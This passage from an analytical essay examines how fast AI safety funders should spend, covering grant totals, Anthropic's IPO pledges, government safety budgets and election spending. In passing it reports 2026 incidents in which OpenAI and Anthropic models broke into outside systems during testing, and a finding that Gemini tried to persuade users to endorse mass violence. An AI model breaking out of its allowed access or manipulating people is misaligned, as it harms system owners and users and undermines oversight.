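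In March 2026, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Grantmakers had to divide their time between making larger grants to existing organisations and helping to create new ones, and he preferred to build organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By May, his staff expected to direct around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

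August was unusual, so multiplying its total by twelve would overstate the year's spending. Still, the year will reach $1 billion if the other eleven months average about $59 million. The totals now depend mainly on a few very large grants. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is the grantmaker's largest AI safety grant ever, and nearly as much as it committed in all of 2024. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

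Approvals have also become faster. A typical grant now needs approval only from the grantmaker who investigated it and one other person. Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for his institute, which will bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. At about $333,000 each, 30 people would use up $10 million in a year, so if hiring goes well, the funder will soon have to decide whether to give more, with some results to judge by.

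Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations. Its Project Tailwind offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it, with more for exceptional teams. The $20 million is 80 times what MATS got in 2019.

Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the urgency. One is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the revenue growth of AI companies and personal experience of using AI daily. The other is that it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them.

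Claire Zabel leads a team at Coefficient Giving that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject, and together they hedge across different arrival dates. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer to arrive. Although its budget has grown, it still turns down many good proposals.

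### Spending rates

At the end of 2025 Moskovitz had a personal fortune of about $11 billion, and Good Ventures held about $10 billion more. The couple also had money in donor-advised funds, but its size isn't public, so the rates below use $21 billion and are slightly too high.

Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, including just over $200 million from other donors. The other $800 million or so came from the couple, or 3.8% of their $21 billion fortune. Forbes India's figure of more than $600 million for fiscal 2025 gives a rate of 2.9%. The two figures cover different twelve-month periods, and perhaps only one includes promises not yet paid. A 5% return would have brought in $1.05 billion, more than either figure, so the fortune would have grown.

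The $2 billion expected in 2026 is 9.5% of the same wealth. The actual rate may be higher, because known commitments already exceed $2 billion: $1 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities, over $1 billion to AI and over $150 million to biosecurity. But some of the money comes from other donors, which lowers the couple's rate. If the couple gave $2 billion every year and earned 5% a year on the rest, their money would run out in about fifteen years.

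The spending rate for AI alone depends on how much of their fortune the couple intend for AI, which they have not announced. Cook and Corlouer used one sixth as a minimum. If the split follows 2026 giving instead, AI's share is about half. The table uses Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building, and assumes nearly all the money is the couple's.

| Wealth meant for AI | Rate in 2025 ($351 million) | Rate in 2026 ($1 billion) |
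|---|---|---|
| One sixth ($3.5 billion) | 10% | 29% |
| Half ($10.5 billion) | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| All of it ($21 billion) | 1.7% | 4.8% |

For comparison, the simple formula gave 12.6% for the Metaculus median, if money becomes useless when transformative AI arrives. The $80 million that went to AI in 2021 was 0.45% of a $17.8 billion fortune, so the share of the fortune going to AI has grown about tenfold in five years.

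The couple are already spending far faster than the plan that Manifund attributes to MacAskill. Giving 5% of $21 billion by the end of 2029 would total $1.05 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026 alone. The pace is still rising. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that total commitments to GiveWell's recommendations would reach $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. If AI commitments stay at $1 billion a year, the two will total $7.5 billion over those three years, or 36% of the couple's 2025 wealth, which is within Manifund's range of 30% to 50% by the end of 2029.

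Tuna's description fits these numbers. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she says that she and Moskovitz "approach a spend-down rate", meaning a pace that would eventually use up their fortune. She also regrets that Open Philanthropy was slow to act on lead poisoning after identifying it as a possible cause to fund in 2019. It had waited partly to get more data, and children suffered irreversible harm in the meantime.

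Tallinn's spending rates are harder to estimate. The overview puts his wealth at about $900 million, so SFF's total grants in 2024 were about 2.2% of it, and its $35 million in 2025 was about 3.9%. These rates are too high because other donors also contribute to SFF. They are also too high if Tallinn has become richer since that estimate, which is likely if Chen is right that his wealth depends heavily on AI.

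### What made the pace change?

Funders increased their spending in response to shorter timelines, but slowly. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from 2040 to July 2032 between October 2022 and August 2025. Yet Open Philanthropy spent no more on AI safety in 2023 and 2024 than it had in 2021, if the counts are comparable. Berger writes in his letter that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and only recently came to see continued fast progress as the default. Tuna says that for years she didn't fully share her AI colleagues' urgency, and that accumulating evidence of progress changed her mind. Spending seems to have followed the beliefs of the people in charge, who changed their minds later than the forecasters did.

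SFF's giving has not risen steadily, although Tallinn has worried about AI for as long as almost any donor. Zvi, who advised the fund in 2025, saw more good applications than it could pay for, so the limit was probably how much money Tallinn chose to release, rather than staff or projects. Tallinn may be giving more through other channels, such as Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to distribute $20 million in 2026 with money from him, Moskovitz and others.

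The increase in AI grants seems to owe more to the wealth the couple expect than to the wealth they have already gained. Their fortune rose by about 18% between Cook and Corlouer's estimate and late 2025, while yearly AI commitments rose more than twelvefold. Reid writes that Good Ventures is accelerating because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years, its own and other people's. That reason applies to malaria as much as to alignment, and in July Coefficient Giving raised its planned 2026 allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. Since health grants have grown too, shorter timelines can't be the only cause of the increase in AI grants, unless the couple also want to finish their health giving before transformative AI arrives.

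Coefficient Giving has also lowered its bar for global health grants, as one would expect when later money is likely to be plentiful. It used to require each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the grantmaker halved this bar in 2026, the same year its total giving roughly doubled, which is the pattern η = 1 would produce. This is only weak evidence about AI safety grants, because the bar applies to health and because expecting new donors would also lower it.

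Grantmakers themselves most often cite limited staff as the reason. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, predicts that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would direct more than $30 million in their first year. The post argues that if the team hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. The shortage also forced the team to close an open call for proposals so that staff could instead look for people to found organisations that the field lacks.

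A commenter who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF found this hard to believe. SFF's temporary grantmakers work for a month or two and move millions of dollars to established organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter could name five that could each absorb another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that some organisations with funding gaps want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, some would use extra money for work below its funding bar, and others are waiting their turn. Finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist takes far more time than answering an application.

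A funder that is short of staff can still increase its spending, because the shortage limits how many organisations it can create much more than how much it can add to the budgets of groups it already knows. Coefficient Giving has recently made many grants of the second kind. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, and grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over the next two years. By the bulletin's count, Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, so $1 billion is about $14 million per person, compared with less than $4 million at SFF. Faster approvals and bigger grants have let it increase its spending before the new staff arrive.

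Scandal sharply reduced funding when FTX collapsed, but its effect since then is harder to see. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention reputation when it explains its pace of spending. Berger acknowledges that effective altruism has "taken a lot of reputational hits", and Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes a movement still reckoning with Bankman-Fried. Berger worries about growth because he expects that handling more money for more donors will tempt his staff to become cautious and pass over the kind of odd, early projects that make up much of the record he is proud of.

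## How much new money is coming from the owners of AI companies, and when?

Anthropic's stock market debut set the date for the wave of AI money that funders had been expecting all year. On 18 November 2026 the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, closed at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 by Monday 23 November (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Anthropic's largest charitable commitments are in shares, so their value changes with the share price.

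### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund looks like the firmest commitment. According to the S-1 that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public, it has put 846.8 million shares into the fund, 5% of the total at the end of June. They are worth $70 billion at the offer price. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic decides what it gives and to whom. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that disclosure is voluntary under this arrangement. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year.

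Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees have joined a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. Longer-serving staff get three shares for every one they pledge, and newer staff get one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. Employees also receive extra votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

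Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which is the largest commitment and the least certain. The company's S-1 describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided the timing, amounts or recipients.

| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | Who decides where it goes | When shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
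| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | Employees, for their own gifts | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each co-founder | Partly from about mid-May 2027, the rest by 18 November 2027 |

The dates are based on the lockup, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell their shares. The lockup could end somewhat earlier, once Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results.

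The commitments total about $249 billion, or 17% of the company at the offer price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* gives Anthropic's own figure as roughly 20%. Charities could not turn all of this into cash quickly, because they would need buyers for about three times as many shares as Anthropic sold in its offering, and rushing the sale would push the price down.

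### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, owns 26% of the company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the stake at about $130 billion, which was its value when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $220 billion.

Unlike the Anthropic founders' pledges, the OpenAI Foundation's money already belongs to a charity. OpenAI announced at the restructuring that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to two areas, health and "AI resilience", which it described as protecting society against harm from AI, much as the cybersecurity industry protects computer networks. It did not say how the sum would be divided. If half went to resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving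 expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But resilience could include much work that AI safety funders would not count as AI safety, such as ordinary security products for hospitals and banks.

The foundation has given away very little compared with what it owns. In its first big round of grants, in December 2025, it gave 208 community nonprofits $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the $130 billion. It has since hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its life sciences work, so health may get large grants before resilience does.

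### How much might they give each year?

The best-known estimate of the yearly total comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. According to KSL, she estimated in a May 2026 blog post that leading American AI companies could generate $37 billion or more a year in new giving. TNW's figure of $40 billion is so close to hers that it may not be independent. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

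Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion a year counts what people intend to give. The actual amount depends on what share of their wealth they give away each year. Anthropic's commitments and the OpenAI Foundation's stake total $380 billion to $470 billion, depending on OpenAI's valuation. The donors would have to give 8–10% of that each year to reach $37 billion. At 5%, the minimum that American law sets for most private foundations, they would give $19 billion to $23 billion a year. OpenAI's employees and investors, and donors from other AI companies, could add more. But the total also includes all $112 billion from Anthropic's founders, who may change their minds.

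### How much of it would go to AI safety?

The companies' announcements so far point mostly to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company intends to keep its AI safety research in-house. For the new fund, it suggests large gifts to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is workers who lose out because of AI.

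Anthropic's other recent commitments follow the same pattern. It has set aside $200 million for the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift is 9% of the $440 million total, and Canelakes counts it as policy spending rather than charity. The Public Benefit Fund could not make a similar gift because Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or politics.

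Anthropic's founders and staff may care more about AI safety, because many have ties to effective altruism. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, mentions an expectation that most of the new funding for causes linked to the movement will go to AI safety. Conrad, who makes grants for alternative proteins, thinks the rest could still double funding for animal welfare or global health. But the White House has criticised Anthropic's links to the movement, which may make prominent donors prefer less contentious causes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

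Nobody has published a breakdown, so the next table shows results for several possible ones. Each cell shows how many times larger AI safety giving would become, compared with an estimated $1.2 billion a year now. That estimate is Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 plus a rough allowance for everyone else.

| New giving per year, all causes | 5% goes to AI safety | 10% goes to AI safety | 30% goes to AI safety |
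|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| $37 billion | 2.5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| $100 billion | 5.2 | 9.3 | 26 |

AI safety giving could therefore rise tenfold, but only if Ransohoff's full sum arrives and about 30% of it goes to AI safety. With a 10% share, which fits the companies' announcements better, giving would grow about fourfold.

### What a tenfold rise would mean for today's funders

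If AI safety giving grows tenfold within three years, from $1.2 billion to $12 billion a year, then at η = 1 a dollar given in three years does a tenth as much good as a dollar given today. To break even, a funder who saves must turn each dollar into ten, which takes a return of 115% a year for three years (2.15³ ≈ 10). At an ordinary 5% return, a dollar grows to $1.16, which does about 12% as much good as giving the dollar today. If there is also a 10% chance each year that transformative AI arrives and makes the savings useless, the break-even return rises to about 140%.

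The result is less extreme if giving grows less or if returns diminish more slowly. This table shows the yearly return at which saving for three years does as much good as giving now, ignoring the chance that AI arrives in the meantime:

| AI safety giving in three years | η = 0.5 | η = 0.7 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Four times today's level | 26% | 38% | 59% |
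| Ten times today's level | 47% | 71% | 115% |

Even in the mildest case, an ordinary share portfolio doesn't earn enough. AI shares might earn enough, but then the new donors would also have more to give.

The calculation assumes that the number of good projects stays the same. If that number doubles in three years, a tenfold rise in giving is equivalent to a fivefold rise with no new projects, and the break-even return at η = 1 falls from 115% to 71%. Early spending on new organisations therefore also helps later donors by giving them more good projects to fund.

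Taken literally, the formula implies that existing funders should raise the field's spending almost at once to about $10 billion a year, so that a dollar does nearly as much good now as later. They don't have the staff to do that. Coefficient Giving already commits about $14 million per member of its AI safety staff, and at that rate $10 billion would need about 700 people, ten times as many as it has. The same shortage of staff will slow the new donors.

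Crowding will also be uneven. Anthropic's money may be plentiful for technical research and scarce for campaigns that would restrict Anthropic. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, cannot pay for election campaigns and can fund little lobbying. For an individual donor without these limits, political work may keep most of its value as research becomes crowded. Such a donor has less reason to hurry, except to meet election dates.

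### Reasons to doubt the wave

The commitments amount to about three billion Anthropic shares, so each $1 fall in the share price reduces their value by about $3 billion. The price moved by more than $30 in the first three trading days. If it fell 80% below the offer price, the kind of crash Chen asked his contacts about, the commitments would be worth $50 billion instead of $249 billion. Founders who had lost most of their wealth might also be less willing to give away 80% of what remained.

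New donors may also be slow to give. KSL quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, who says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier generations did, because they see great danger and great promise in what they build. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, also expects them to give faster. However, his company gains when employees put shares into its accounts, and the law doesn't require such accounts to pay anything out by a given date. If all the staff pledges come from current employees, about 2,600 new donors have pledged an average of almost $9 million each, before the company's match. Most of them have probably never run a grant programme.

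The money could also come too late. The founders' lockup may last until 18 November 2027, and the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before the end of that year. If that happens, today's funders will have to pay for most of the work done before transformative AI arrives.

These doubts change the calculation a lot. Suppose the tenfold rise has only a 50% chance of happening, and that otherwise AI safety giving stays as it is. At η = 1, a later dollar does a tenth as much good as a dollar today if the rise happens and the same amount if it doesn't, so on average it does 0.55 times as much. The break-even return falls from 115% to 22% a year. If the chance of the rise is 75%, the break-even return is 45%, and if the chance is 25%, it is 9%. Even a modest chance that the money never arrives therefore makes saving much more attractive,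 though an ordinary 5% return still falls short in all three cases.

Savings are most useful if the wave of new money fails to arrive, so it matters what the saver owns. Suppose that over the three years AI shares quadruple if the wave comes and halve if it doesn't, with an even chance of each, while a steady fund grows to 1.16 times its value either way. The AI shares grow 2.25-fold on average, but a dollar in them does only 0.45 times as much good as a dollar given now, compared with 0.64 times for a dollar in the steady fund. This is because the AI shares gain value when money is plentiful and lose it when other funders have disappeared. A funder who wants a reserve in case the wave fails should keep it outside the AI industry.

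### Preparing anyway

Conrad says some grantmakers are already raising their spending to make the jump less sudden. In August, Conrad warned that there might be as little as nine months to get many new projects started. Nine months from then is almost exactly when most of Anthropic's staff will be able to sell their shares.

Preparing for new money can be worth a lot even if the money may not come. Suppose again that there is an even chance of a tenfold rise in funding. If $1 billion of the new money goes to a field that isn't ready, each dollar does a tenth as much good as a dollar today. If early grants have built organisations that can use it well, each dollar does three tenths as much. The improvement is worth $200 million of today's giving if the money comes, and $100 million on average, so funders should be willing to spend up to $100 million now to achieve it. The real value could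 be much lower if the new donors pick different organisations.

The safest preparations are useful whether or not the money comes. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, found that many recipients need a mobile phone to receive payments. This year it raised money for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones, at about $15 each. If the new money doesn't come, it can still use the phones for the households it already reaches. Similarly, a training programme would still benefit from improving its selection, and a grantmaker from hiring and training new staff.

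Founding large organisations is riskier, because they cannot survive without the new donors, much as many grantees depended on FTX in 2022. Funders can reduce this risk by promising new organisations two or three years of funding at a size existing donors could sustain, and expanding them only when new gifts arrive. This costs more upfront than a one-year grant, but staff can join without their jobs depending on Anthropic's share price.

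## Are governments and AI companies making philanthropic money less important?

Governments and AI companies also pay for AI safety work, though so far much less than philanthropists do. The British and American institutes that test advanced AI models have a combined budget of roughly $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But governments can make laws and companies control the models, so their actions affect how much philanthropic money can achieve, and when.

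### What governments spend

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before companies release them, and studies their risks. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, a little under $90 million, and has more than 100 technical staff. In June 2025, the government set aside £240 million for it, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, which would last about three and a half years at £66 million a year.

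In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify the period the money covers. AISI's budget will nearly triple for a year if it gets everything in that year, or rise by about 60% if the money has to last three years.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding increase to the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing. The same budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

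techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from a technology trade association, counts more than £415 million for AI security in total. About £295 million of that is for defences against biological threats and hackers. Philanthropists who pay for biosecurity therefore have more reason to worry about crowding than those who pay for research on whether AI systems do what people intend.

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Only part of this money comes from the government. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and several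 philanthropic funds.

Early in 2026, Capacity and Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, expected a second round of grants later that year. By August, the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. A funder who had left this research to the government would have had to change plans within months. Griffin reports more than 800 applications to the first round, so about 740 failed. If one in ten of those deserved funding, at the average grant of £450,000, supporting them would cost about £33 million, and reviewers have already read the proposals.

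The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 financial year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Slides from NIST (2026) list a CAISI budget of $11 million and a request for $28 million in 2027, which Congress would have to approve. Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reports. The requested $28 million would still be less than the $35 million a year that Coefficient Giving's staff have recommended for Redwood.

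CAISI's workload is growing too. In June 2026 Trump ordered the government to evaluate the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. The source is *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money. Founders Pledge considers the EU furthest ahead because its AI Office was due on 2 August to become the first regulator with binding powers over such models. But it describes all three agencies as small teams that need outside experts to do their basic jobs.

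The government figures here are budgets, requests and awards. None is an audited account of what a government spent on AI safety.

### What AI companies spend

Safety spending inside AI companies is harder to measure. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also makes it a better product, so two companies doing the same work could report very different safety budgets. The staff numbers published by outsiders are unaudited estimates.

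Gifts to outside bodies are easier to count, but they aren't a good guide to the total. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, which is based on what it charges customers. The laboratory will use them to detect biological threats, not to check on OpenAI or Anthropic.

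The 2026 incidents gave companies a stronger commercial reason to contain their own agents, since a break-in can drive away customers and bring regulation. Philanthropists might therefore expect companies to pay for more containment research. Company money is less suited to investigating such incidents. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, but people have more reason to trust investigators who don't depend on OpenAI for their income. If such incidents continue, money that keeps investigators independent will become more valuable.

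### Two effects on timing

Suppose a funder can pay for tests of AI models today or invest the money for three years at 5%. If a government agency is paying for the same tests by then, the funder will have to spend the money on its next-best project, which does, say, 40% as much good per dollar. A dollar saved would grow to $1.16 but do only 46% as much good as a dollar spent on the tests now.

Outside money can also make the tests more useful. Suppose that in three years a regulator has the staff and powers to make companies fix the problems that testers find, so tests lead to fixes twice as often as they do now. A dollar saved until then would do 2.3 times as much good as a dollar spent now.

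The table also shows what happens if there is a 10% chance each year that transformative AI arrives and makes the savings useless:

| Effect of outside money on the tests | Good done by a saved dollar | With a 10% yearly chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for them instead | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| None | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Makes them twice as useful | 2.3 | 1.7 |

With the risk of arrival included, outside money has to make the tests nearly a fifth more useful before waiting is worthwhile.

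Funders don't need to be sure that a government will take over a project, and they usually can't be, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows. In the first example, giving now is better whenever the funder thinks a takeover is more than about 23% likely, even if there is no chance of AI arriving early. If the takeover never happens, the money still paid for tests that somebody needed.

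The case for waiting assumes that good testers will still be there in three years, but they may run out of money first. The regulator would then have powers but nobody to do the tests. A funder who expects regulation to make testing more valuable should therefore keep a team going now and save the money for expanding it.

### What is left for philanthropists?

One might expect governments and companies to avoid independent testing, advocacy, criticism of companies and unpopular research. Actual grants support this only in part.

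Governments pay for testing, but AISI and CAISI rely on companies' voluntary cooperation, and even an agency with legal powers can lack the means to use them. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, another nonprofit, to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Both were working for the EU AI Office, which needed the results before its powers took effect in August and couldn't do the work itself in time.

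FAR.AI's earlier work is an example of useful criticism. It found that Google's Gemini refused to endorse mass violence when asked directly, but would try to persuade users to endorse it. Google then built its own tests for manipulation, and Gemini's compliance with requests for such persuasion fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge considers Google the only major AI company that formally tracks manipulation in its safety framework, so Google's competitors may have similar problems that nobody is paid to find.

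Companies fund advocacy when it suits them, as Anthropic did with its gifts to Public First Action. Philanthropists are more likely to be needed for campaigns that all the companies dislike, or that would restrict Anthropic in particular.

Unpopular research is the weakest item on the list, because governments are willing to pay for unusual ideas. The Alignment Project has funded learning theory, economics and cognitive science, as well as work on "Scientist AI" by the nonprofit LawZero. Governments seem less willing to pay for dull work that benefits many organisations. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose data standard, adopted by CAISI, makes test results from different companies comparable. It also gave $301,600 to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity so that they don't all respond separately to each new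 model.

The last of the five grants was meant to protect AISI itself. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls and press work, because it thought political support for the institute had weakened and would cost far more to rebuild than to defend. This work suits a charity because civil servants can't easily campaign for their own institute's budget.

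A few months later AISI received the extra £120 million. If a pound in AISI's budget does as much good as a pound of grants, the $100,000 would have been worth giving even if it raised the chance of the increase by only about one in 1,600. But the think tank may have had no effect. The security incidents had already put governments under pressure, and techUK had asked for more AISI funding on behalf of industry. Funders can't delay a grant like this, because it has to arrive before the government sets its budget.

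### Money for and against AI regulation

In 2025, major figures in the AI industry planned to outspend safety advocates roughly tenfold, but the two sides spent similar amounts on the November 2026 midterm elections.

Both sides worked mainly through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic.

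The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by late September | $125 million | $80 million |
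| Spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million (its own figure) |
| Spent on one New York primary | $8.1 million | about $15 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported these results.

The sums raised are uncertain. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. In June, KERA News (2026) put Leading the Future's fundraising at just over $75 million, based on a tally of federal filings. Some of the difference may be pledges, which donors can withdraw. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

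Meta also announced $65 million for state-level contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). If all of that counts as money against regulation, opponents of regulation had about $190 million to Public First's $80 million.

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that half of Public First's $80 million came from Anthropic, which barred the group from spending that money on elections. That leaves about $40 million for elections, so the $63 million probably includes issue campaigns or money from affiliated groups. Stan cites an independent tracker that found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races, while the two networks' totals add up to $117 million.

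The amount spent seems to have had little to do with who won. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the New York primary, but its candidate, Alex Bores, lost. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence that its spending worked, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. One of the candidates Leading the Future spent the most on, who ran for Senate in heavily Republican South Carolina, lost. Its network also spent over $2 million supporting Florida's new governor, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

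By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good to society, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. A former adviser to Joe Biden argued that members of Congress would now fear voters on AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. If so, political money may have been most useful before voters cared, as Manifund's case for early giving would suggest, and money saved for 2028 may buy less influence.

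Voters' worries don't automatically turn into laws, however. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, so 41 senators can block a bill. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in could create an opening for a law at any time, and advocates will need a bill and allies in Congress ready when it comes.

An individual donor could change the balance more easily here than in research. A gift of $10 million would add about 25% to the $40 million that Public First raised from donors other than Anthropic, but less than 1% to the field's $1.2 billion of philanthropic giving. It would also make the campaign less dependent on Anthropic, a company it is trying to regulate. Judging by the evidence from 2026, though, the money would probably do more good paying for people to draft bills and brief members of Congress than for advertisements in one primary.

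## Which kinds of foundation or fund suit fast giving, and which suit slow giving?

The legal form of a fund affects how slowly a donor may give, who can change the pace, and how likely the money is to survive a long wait. Almost any form allows a donor to give quickly, so these differences matter most to donors who want to save. The form also limits what the money can pay for. For example, a private foundation, the usual form for a large charitable fortune, can't pay for election campaigns.

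### What each form allows

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. According to PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, American law requires it to spend at least 5% of the market value of its investments each year on grants, reasonable administrative costs and investments made for a charitable purpose. A foundation can therefore meet part of this minimum by hiring grantmakers.

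Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015), a foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the required amount. After that, it owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. It owes a further 100% if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of an official notice, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*.

The rule has two exceptions. A foundation may set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects, and it may count any extra giving towards the minimum for the next five years. Suppose a foundation with $100 million gives $15 million this year, which is $10 million more than it must. If its investments earn 5%, it can then give nothing for two years without owing any tax. A foundation that speeds up its giving because of an alarming forecast can slow down again if the forecast proves wrong.

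How much the 5% minimum costs a funder depends on the funder's best spending rate. With η = 1 and a constant hazard, there is a simple formula for the cost of spending at the wrong rate. Let x be the actual rate divided by the best rate. The funder does as much good as if it had spent at the best rate but started with only this fraction of its money:

fraction = x · e^(1−x)

The first factor, x, reflects the size of this year's gifts, and the second reflects how much money the funder keeps for later. If the best rate is 2%, a 5% minimum makes x equal to 2.5 and the fraction 56%, so the rule harms the funder as much as losing 44% of its money would. If the best rate is 3.9%, the figure for the expert panel's 2050 median, the harm is equivalent to losing only about 3%. If the best rate is 12.6%, the figure for the Metaculus median, the rule does no harm.

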